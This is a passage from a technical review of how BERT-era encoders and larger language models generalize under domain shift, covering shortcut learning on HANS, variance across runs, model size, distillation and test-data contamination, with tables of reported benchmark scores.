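Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, MNLI accuracy stopped rising after about three epochs, but HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. The model also took more than 15 epochs to fit the high-overlap counterexamples in its training data almost perfectly. A developer who stops when the training-domain score levels off may therefore stop too early. Models learning the shortcut before its exceptions may also explain the V-shaped relation between MNLI accuracy and accuracy on other inference datasets.

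### One hundred runs of the same model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT Base on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The table gives the range of accuracy across the runs.

| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
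| HANS, shortcut fails: lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, shortcut fails: subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, shortcut fails: constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

On sentences with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across BERT runs. Someone who tested only the best run could conclude that BERT usually distinguishes subject from object, or that it never does if they tested only the worst. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later research found the more successful runs and the shortcut-using runs in separate regions of the space of possible weights. MNLI accuracy does not distinguish the two kinds of run.

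These runs are also a better baseline for measuring the effect of longer fine-tuning. They lasted three epochs and averaged about 57% on all of HANS. Accuracy at 20 epochs was 62.5%, so the gain is about six points, not the nine implied by the earlier single result of 53.8%. Most of the gain is in the lexical overlap group, where MNLI has the most counterexamples. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different software.

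Comparing models on one run each can easily be misleading on such a test, because the standard deviation on the difficult lexical overlap pairs is 12 points. If two designs were equally good and equally variable, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of √2 × 12 ≈ 17 points, so chance could produce a difference of up to about 33 points in either direction. Averaging five runs of each would reduce this to about 15 points. Across all of HANS the spread is smaller, and RoBERTa Base's lead over BERT Base in the five-run averages is far too large to be due to chance.

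Runs on ordinary text from a new source may vary much less. When Taillé and colleagues trained models with BERT Large to find names in news articles, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.3 points on OntoNotes and 0.8 on WNUT's tweets and comments. However, they kept BERT's weights fixed, which probably reduced the variation. If results on film reviews vary by a similar amount, BERT Base's 7.7-point lead over the GloVe LSTM in the matched pair is too large to be explained by variation between runs, but each model in that comparison was run only once.

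Results for BERT Large need particular caution. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT Base and BERT Large on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for Base and 2.24 for Large. In the 2020 benchmark, BERT Large scored 6.3 points below BERT Base after the shift from Headlines to MSRpar, and an unlucky run could explain part of that gap.

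### Words absent from the training data

Pretraining might also help with words that never appear in the labelled data, because BERT can split them into pieces and adjust the pieces' vectors to the context.

Taillé and colleagues tested this directly for names. They separated names that occurred in the training articles from entirely new ones, which share no significant word with any training name of the same type. Each cell gives F1 on seen names, then on new names. All the models pass their word vectors to an LSTM trained on the news articles.

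| Word vectors | CoNLL (training domain) | OntoNotes | WNUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.1 / 81.1 | 93.7 / 57.4 | 53.9 / 13.3 |
| GloVe and characters | 95.3 / 83.1 | 93.9 / 60.4 | 55.9 / 19.6 |
| ELMo's word vectors only | 95.8 / 83.5 | 93.6 / 66.1 | 52.3 / 32.6 |
| Full ELMo | 95.9 / 85.8 | 94.3 / 72.4 | 55.8 / 36.5 |
| BERT Large | 95.7 / 82.2 | 95.1 / 73.5 | 57.4 / 32.4 |

BERT beats GloVe on OntoNotes by 1.4 points for seen names and 16.1 for new ones. On CoNLL, its lead is only 1.1 points even for new names, so the benefit appears mainly when the source changes.

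ELMo's word vectors depend only on spelling before context is added, so the gains from spelling and context can be measured separately. On new names in WNUT, replacing GloVe and characters with these vectors adds 13.0 points, and adding ELMo's pretrained context adds another 3.9. On OntoNotes, the gains are 5.7 and 6.3. Spelling probably matters more on WNUT because GloVe lacks about 20% of the words in WNUT names, compared with 3% in OntoNotes names.

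For sentiment, the available test uses text from the same sources as the training data. In *Contextual Embeddings*, Arora, May and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with GloVe and with random word vectors, keeping all the vectors fixed during training. They split each test set in half by how many words in each text were unseen in training. BERT's lead over random vectors was larger in the half with more unseen words on all seven tasks (six sentence classification, one named entity recognition). Its lead over GloVe was larger in that half on only two tasks, presumably because GloVe also has useful vectors for most words missing from the labelled data.

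On SST, BERT's lead over GloVe was larger for sentences where context mattered more. It was 6.0 points larger for sentences whose words had appeared with mixed labels in training, and 7.8 points larger for sentences with grammatical links between distant words. It was 2.8 points smaller for sentences with more unseen words.

Splitting words into pieces can also mislead a model. In an example from *AVocaDo* (2021), BERT-style splitting turns "otterbox", a maker of electronics accessories, into "otter" and "box". In machine translation, *Subword Regularization* (2018) found that varying how words were split during training helped more on new kinds of text than on familiar ones. This is indirect evidence that splitting affects robustness, but it is not evidence that splitting makes BERT more robust than an LSTM. The vocabulary explanation remains a conjecture for sentiment and inference under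 domain shift.

### From challenge sets to ordinary text

HANS consists entirely of pairs with complete word overlap, while only about 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs fit the shortcut or contradict it, by the count in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. Let h be the share of such pairs in a domain, and q the share of them on which the shortcut gives the right label. If h stays the same after a shift, a model that always uses the shortcut on these pairs loses

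h × (q on the training domain − q on the shifted domain)

If h = 0.6% and q falls from 89% to zero, overall accuracy drops by only about half a percentage point. BERT led ESIM on MNLI by more than 12 points after both were trained on SNLI, so complete word overlap cannot explain much of that lead. Partial overlap and other shortcuts could explain more of it, but Tu and colleagues did not test BERT on an ordinary change of genre. They also caution that test sets of this kind often cover only one type of shift.

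A change of genre may leave a shortcut's reliability almost unchanged. McCoy and colleagues suspect that counterexamples are scarce in all of MNLI's genres because crowdworkers wrote the second sentences in the same way throughout. Research on invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method that penalises reliance on features whose relation to the label varies between sources, is consistent with this. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that IRM helped little when researchers used MNLI's genres as the sources, but more when they constructed sources with different amounts of a known bias. A model could therefore use the same shortcut in every genre and show almost no generalization gap.

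Grunenwald and colleagues also planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They trained a linear classifier on fixed vectors from DistilBERT, then tested it where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label. Across the nine experiments, the classifier scored 6.9 to 58.1 points lower with ordinary training than with IRM. In six of the nine, about a fifth of the training examples were counterexamples, far more than in MNLI. Pretraining and many counterexamples are therefore not always enough, at least when the pretrained weights are fixed and the shortcut is very reliable.

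In question answering, some ordinary test sets reveal reliance on shortcuts and others do not. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked pretrained models trained on SQuAD in two ways: by accuracy on each of several datasets, and by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to the question's words. They measured reliance as the relative drop in accuracy on SQuAD questions that the shortcut cannot solve. They then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

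τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that are in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (training domain) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
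| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

TriviaQA and NewsQA are only slightly more informative about shortcuts than SQuAD, and SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are much less so. One reason may be that the datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa Large on TriviaQA or SearchQA, it relied on the shortcuts about five times as much as when they used SQuAD. *Think Twice* (2023) likewise warns that a model can do better on a new dataset by learning shortcuts that also work there. The same study found that larger models with more pretraining data mostly relied less on shortcuts.

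## Whether larger pretrained models are more robust

Recent large language models usually do better on unfamiliar text than fine-tuned models of BERT's size. They also differ from BERT in training data and in how people use them, so this alone does not show that size makes a model robust. Within one model family, the larger version usually scores higher on a shifted domain, but its generalization gap is often no smaller.

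### Current language models and fine-tuned encoders

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with two BERT-type encoders on social media posts in five languages. The task was to recognise joy, sadness, anger or fear, which is close to sentiment analysis but finer-grained. GPT-6 Luna received instructions but no labelled examples. The researchers fine-tuned each encoder on one dataset at a time, then tested it on that dataset and the others. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the eight datasets on which they tested every system.

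| System | Fine-tuned on the test dataset | Fine-tuned on another dataset | Used as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| tabularisai (encoder) | 69.4 | 53.6 | 50.2 |
| XLM-EMO (encoder) | 69.0 | 59.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | – | 68.0 |
| Strands Decider 2B | – | – | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | – | – | 53.3 |

On average, GPT-6 Luna comes within 1.4 points of the encoders trained on the dataset they are tested on, and it beats those trained on another dataset by 8.4 and 14.4 points. The results vary widely by dataset. On German posts from the BRIGHTER dataset, GPT-6 Luna scores 85.4 and the tabularisai encoder trained on that dataset scores 71.2. On GoEmotions, the largest dataset, GPT-6 Luna scores 56.3 and the encoder scores 77.8. The datasets also follow different annotation rules, so part of an encoder's drop on a new dataset probably comes from differences in the labels rather than the text.

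The last two rows show that size does not explain every difference between models. Both models have 2 billion parameters and the same base model, yet they differ by ten points. Piccolo and colleagues attribute the difference to Strands Decider's further training.

For natural language inference, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned three large language models on 10,000 SNLI pairs, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later encoder, on all 550,000. The "challenge" datasets in the table are those on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%. The rest, including MNLI, are "standard". Scores for fine-tuned models are averages over five runs.

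| Model | SNLI | Standard shifted sets | Challenge shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | 92.6 | 76.9 | 42.6 |
| DeBERTa Base | 92.6 | 76.3 | 42.0 |
| DeBERTa Large | 93.1 | 79.5 | 48.4 |
| Command R | 91.1 | 82.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 79.6 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 81.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 85.0 | 83.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, not fine-tuned | 82.4 | 79.2 | 76.9 |

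RoBERTa Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash have the same accuracy on SNLI, the training domain, so training-domain accuracy cannot explain Gemini's lead of 4.5 points on the standard sets and 23.3 on the challenge sets. The 23.3-point lead calls for some caution because three of the six challenge sets come from ANLI, which is deliberately difficult. Gemini leads by about 33 points on those three and by 14 on the others.

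Gemini had also seen less than 2% as many SNLI pairs as RoBERTa, so it had less chance to learn SNLI's peculiarities. The last two rows suggest that this matters, since fine-tuning raised Gemini's SNLI accuracy by ten points but lowered its accuracy on the challenge sets by eleven. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness. On the standard sets, though, DeBERTa Large ties with the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

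### Prompted models in 2023

The same trade-off had appeared two years earlier in Yuan and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuned T5 models with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was prompted with a few solved examples. Each cell below gives the score on the training domain, then the average over three shifted datasets.

| Task | Smaller T5, fine-tuned | T5-3B, fine-tuned | text-davinci-003, prompted |
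|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 → 57.5 | 90.6 → 58.7 | 84.6 → 73.7 |
| Natural language inference | 89.4 → 45.5 | 90.6 → 51.9 | 71.2 → 53.2 |
| Question answering | 93.1 → 50.8 | 94.4 → 52.9 | 82.3 → 60.6 |

The smaller T5 outperforms text-davinci-003 on every training domain, but text-davinci-003 does better on seven of the nine shifted datasets. The exceptions are NewsQA, which contains questions about news articles, and WANLI, a set of inference pairs written by GPT-3. Across all five tasks in the study, including toxic language detection and named entity recognition, text-davinci-003 does better on nine of the fifteen shifted datasets.

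Yuan and colleagues picked test sets on which a fine-tuned T5 did badly, so the comparison favoured the prompted model. Datasets that were hard for T5 for some accidental reason were more likely to be included.

Not every larger model did well. LLaMA-7B has more than twice as many parameters as T5-3B, but it averaged only 30.3% on the shifted inference datasets with examples in its prompt. T0-3B, which is the same size as T5-3B, scored 80.8 on SQuAD without any examples, while T5-3B scored 46.6.

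Prompting does not guarantee greater robustness at equal in-domain accuracy either. Liu and colleagues found that on natural language inference and sentiment, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no task training, was no more robust than BERT Base fine-tuned with fill-in-the-blank prompts. But in question answering, zero-shot models are more robust than fine-tuned models with the same in-domain accuracy.

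On in-domain text, larger models often bring little or no gain in accuracy. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with prompted language models on four datasets, including IMDb and SST-2. The prompted models were less accurate or only marginally more accurate, and they cost up to a hundred times as much to run at scale.

### Three questions about size

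GPT-6 Luna differs from an encoder in size, training data and method of use, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. BERT Base and BERT Large differ much less, but "more robust" can still mean that the larger model has a higher shifted-domain score, a smaller gap between its in-domain and shifted-domain scores, or greater effective robustness.

Suppose the larger model scores Δx points higher on the training domain and Δy points higher on the shifted domain, and the line fitted to comparison models has slope b. Then

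change in gap = Δx − Δy

change in effective robustness = Δy − b · Δx

The shifted-domain score improves if Δy is positive, the gap shrinks if Δy is greater than Δx, and effective robustness rises if Δy is greater than b · Δx. If b is below 1, a larger model's gap can widen while its effective robustness rises.

The table applies this to BERT Base and BERT Large, using the earlier sections' scores and lines through older models. Each cell gives the figure for Base, then for Large.

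| Shift | Shifted-domain score | Gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 88.3 | 4.4 → 5.3 | 2.3 → 1.6 |
| SQuAD → Reddit | 78.1 → 81.2 | 12.8 → 11.5 | −0.1 → −0.1 |
| SQuAD → Amazon | 77.1 → 80.8 | 13.8 → 11.9 | 1.8 → 2.2 |

BERT Large answers more questions correctly than BERT Base on all three shifted domains, but on IMDb it has a larger gap and lower effective robustness. On Reddit posts, its gap is smaller only by the amount expected from its higher SQuAD score.

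Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2020 that bigger models are not always better, by which they meant that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not reduce the gap between in-domain and shifted-domain scores. Larger image classifiers do have smaller gaps. Their tables contain eight shifts between film reviews, sources of sentence pairs and news sites. BERT Large has a larger gap than BERT Base on five of them, an equal gap on two and a smaller one on one. But it has the higher shifted-domain score on six. For example, after training on CNN, BERT Large answers 59.8% of the Daily Mail questions correctly and BERT Base answers 46.7%, even though BERT Large's gap is 0.8 points larger.

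BERT Large does worse than BERT Base only in the two shifts between Headlines and MSRpar, possibly in part because of an unlucky run. The two gaps in the first row of the table differ by only 0.9 points, which could also be due to chance.

### More sizes of the same model

Two later studies tested whether larger models have higher effective robustness. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of BERT and of GPT-2 on SQuAD, with the same architecture and pretraining text within each family. They averaged each model's effective robustness over 15 other question-answering datasets and found no strong correlation with the number of parameters.

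Liu and colleagues compared five sizes of BERT at equal training-domain scores, as they did in their experiment on the amount of pretraining text. The models ranged from Tiny, with 2 layers and vectors of 128 numbers, to Large, with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

| Training domain | Labelled examples needed by larger models | Average robustness of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment) | Fewer | Higher |
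| MNLI (inference) | Fewer | About the same |
| SQuAD (question answering) | Fewer | About the same |

Even in sentiment analysis, BERT Large was no more robust than BERT Base until both reached about 92% accuracy on IMDb. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because BERT Large needed fewer than 1,000 reviews to reach lower accuracy, and fine-tuning on so little data can be unstable.

In other model families, the larger model's advantage on inference grows under domain shift. In Stacey and colleagues' results, DeBERTa Large is only 0.5 points more accurate than DeBERTa Base on SNLI, but it is 3.1 points more accurate on MNLI's familiar genres and 6.4 points more accurate on the challenge sets. Across older inference models, each additional point on SNLI goes with a 2.3-point rise on MNLI, which would account for only 1.1 of the 3.1 points. T5-3B's lead over the smaller T5 likewise grows from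 1.2 points on MNLI to an average of 6.4 on the shifted inference sets.

These models are more accurate than any of the five BERTs. The V-shaped curves of Yuan and colleagues suggest that accuracy on hard inference sets rises faster once a model is good enough to stop relying on shortcuts. If so, increasing model size may help DeBERTa more than it helps BERT. That would also fit Tu and colleagues' finding that BERT Large did better than BERT Base on HANS.

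### From short reviews to long ones

Larger models are more robust in sentiment analysis, except on one pair of datasets. When Liu and colleagues trained the BERT models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, the larger ones were less robust. The paper describes the larger models' IMDb scores as "lower" in one sentence and "unchanged" in another. Their effective robustness is lower in either case because their SST-2 scores are higher.

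Liu and colleagues attribute this to text length, since a model trained on SST-2 has to apply what it learned to much longer inputs. In their view, a larger BERT learns SST-2 better but is no better at handling longer texts. This obstacle is absent when a model is trained on long texts and tested on short ones.

The length explanation is plausible for BERT, but other large models handle this shift well. RoBERTa beat BERT Large by 4.5 points on it. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) report in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* that T5-11B scored 95.3% on IMDb, only 0.7 points below its SST-2 score. Both models were pretrained differently from BERT, so better pretraining may improve robustness where extra layers alone do not. Cutting the IMDb reviews to a sentence or two would test the length explanation directly. If length is the cause, the larger BERT models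 should then regain their advantage.

### Models with up to 13 billion parameters

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. They took pairs of training and test sets from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022. For each pair, they published the scores of the model with the smallest gap. The table shows some of these scores, using accuracy for sentiment and inference and F1 for question answering.

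| Shift | Model with the smallest gap | Parameters | Training domain | Shifted domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | T5-11B | 11.3 billion | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | DeBERTa-v3-Base | 184 million | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| IMDb → Yelp | OPT-125M | 125 million | 89.1 | 91.0 |
| SNLI → MNLI | T5-3B | 2.8 billion | 92.2 | 88.9 |
| SQuAD → TriviaQA | OPT-13B | 12.8 billion | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| SQuAD → NewsQA | OPT-13B | 12.8 billion | 91.3 | 66.5 |
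| SQuAD → SearchQA | OPT-2.7B | 2.7 billion | 91.6 | 59.9 |
| NewsQA → SQuAD | T5-Large | 737 million | 21.8 | 87.9 |

The model with the smallest accuracy gap can be one of the largest or one of the smallest. In the 2020 benchmark, BERT Base scored 91.8% on IMDb and 87.6% on SST-2, and BERT Large left that gap unchanged. DeBERTa-v3-Base, a later encoder of the same class as BERT Base, had almost the same IMDb accuracy but nearly closed the gap.

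The last row shows why ranking models by their gap can mislead. T5-Large ranks best at generalizing from NewsQA to SQuAD because it scores only 21.8 on NewsQA. That low score probably reflects a fault in training or evaluation, since a model that does so well on Wikipedia text is very unlikely to do that badly on news.

If the tests are too easy, small and large models will look equally robust. For 14 pairs of datasets, many of them in sentiment analysis, at least one fine-tuned model scored above 90% on the training domain and lost no more than three points on the shifted one. Gupta and colleagues argue that these pairs are no longer of much use for measuring robustness. No reading-comprehension model met the same standard, whatever its size. Yuan and colleagues raise a related objection to GLUE-X, a set of shifted tests for GLUE benchmark tasks, saying that its datasets were chosen mainly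 for their popularity.

Larger models did generally do better on simpler tests of ability, though the gains diminished with size. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the 19 models to recognise duplicate questions on Quora, then gave them short tests of skills such as handling negation and word order. All the models scored above 89% on the Quora test data, but accuracy on the skill tests was as low as 51% for OPT-125M. On several skill tests, accuracy fell by ten points from one size to the next, and two newer 13-billion-parameter models did no better than T5-11B.

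### Distilled models

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can reduce robustness in ways that tests on familiar text do not reveal. They cite results on news questions, where models trained on CNN were tested on the Daily Mail. DistilBERT's score fell by 10.2 points and BERT Base's by 6.6.

In the opposite direction, however, DistilBERT gains 7.2 points and BERT Base gains 3.6, so each model loses an average of 1.5 points across the two directions. DistilBERT scores 8 to 12 points lower than BERT Base in every test, but it transfers between the two sites equally well.

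On restaurant reviews, DistilBERT even does slightly better than BERT Base. Its accuracy rises by an average of 0.6 points over the twelve shifts between cuisines, while BERT Base's falls by 0.8. DistilBERT averages 91.6% on unfamiliar cuisines, about a point above BERT Base. A model should not do better on a cuisine because it wasn't trained on it, so DistilBERT's 0.6-point gain is probably due to chance.

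Two other results support the warning somewhat better. On MNLI, DistilBERT trails BERT Base by 3.9 points on the telephone conversations used for training and by 6.7 points on letters. It is also worse at giving low confidence to text that is not a film review, with a false alarm rate of 42.5% against 33.0% for BERT Base. RoBERTa's rate is just as high, so poor results on this test are not limited to distilled models.

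Strands Decider 2B, the small model that did well at recognising emotions, was trained partly by distillation from a model twice its size. It beat encoders trained on another dataset by 3.7 and 11.5 points. So distillation does not always make a model fragile, though Piccolo and colleagues did not test the same model with and without distillation.

### Rewording and noise

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 large language models on benchmarks that were reworded but kept the same source and answers. This measures something narrower than domain shift. After the rewording, larger models' scores fell less on SQuAD and on the medical benchmark AMEGA, but more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

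Small encoders can also compete with GPT-4o-mini on text with misspellings and emoji. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026), RoBERTa Large beat GPT-4o-mini on nearly every noisy version of SNLI and MNLI. ELECTRA-small, a much smaller encoder, did significantly worse than GPT-4o-mini on three versions of SNLI, but overtook it after being trained to handle such noise. Both encoders had been trained on data from the same source as the test data. RoBERTa Large loses that advantage when tested on a new source, as in the experiments of Stacey and colleagues.

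*Same Meaning, Different Scores* suggests that a top-scoring model may simply be the best at fitting a benchmark's particular language, which could explain the MMLU result. If a model's training data included the questions, rewording them removes part of its advantage. This possibility matters for every comparison of large models.

### When the test text may be in the pretraining data

IMDb is clearly a shifted domain for an LSTM trained only on SST-2, because the network has never processed a long amateur review, but it may not be for a language model pretrained on much of the public web. The pretraining data could include the same reviews, possibly alongside the star ratings from which the dataset takes its labels. The model may therefore have learned the labels even though IMDb is absent from its task training.

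Reading unlabelled text of the same kind is less of a problem. It is part of what pretraining is for, and BERT had that benefit on questions about Wikipedia. Contamination is more serious, because the test examples themselves, perhaps with their labels, are in the training data. If a model remembers the answers to a share m of the test and has an accuracy of a on the rest, its score is

m + (1 − m) · a

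Suppose two models would both get 70% on text they had never seen. If the smaller one has memorized 5% of the test answers and the larger one 20%, they score 71.5% and 76%. The larger model appears 4.5 points more robust, although both handle new text equally well. The training-domain test can be contaminated too, so neither the accuracy gap between domains nor effective robustness reliably corrects for memorization.

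Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their large models may have been trained on some of the shifted datasets, and that training data is not fully disclosed even for many models with public weights. The emotion datasets used to test GPT-6 Luna are also public. Contamination is a less likely explanation for the drop in Gemini's challenge scores after fine-tuning, because the test sets did not change.

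Yuan and colleagues argue that the only confirmed shift for large pretrained models is a shift in time, and call for tests on data released after a model's pretraining text was collected. Another approach is to edit the test examples so that remembered answers no longer work. Gupta and colleagues used contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical examples with different correct answers, and counted how often a model got every example in a group right. Flan-T5-11B had already been trained on most of the tasks, but it still did much worse by this measure than on the original examples alone.

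A developer choosing a model for a new source of text can also label a few hundred private examples. This is usually enough to detect differences as large as those between GPT-6 Luna and the encoders trained on other datasets.
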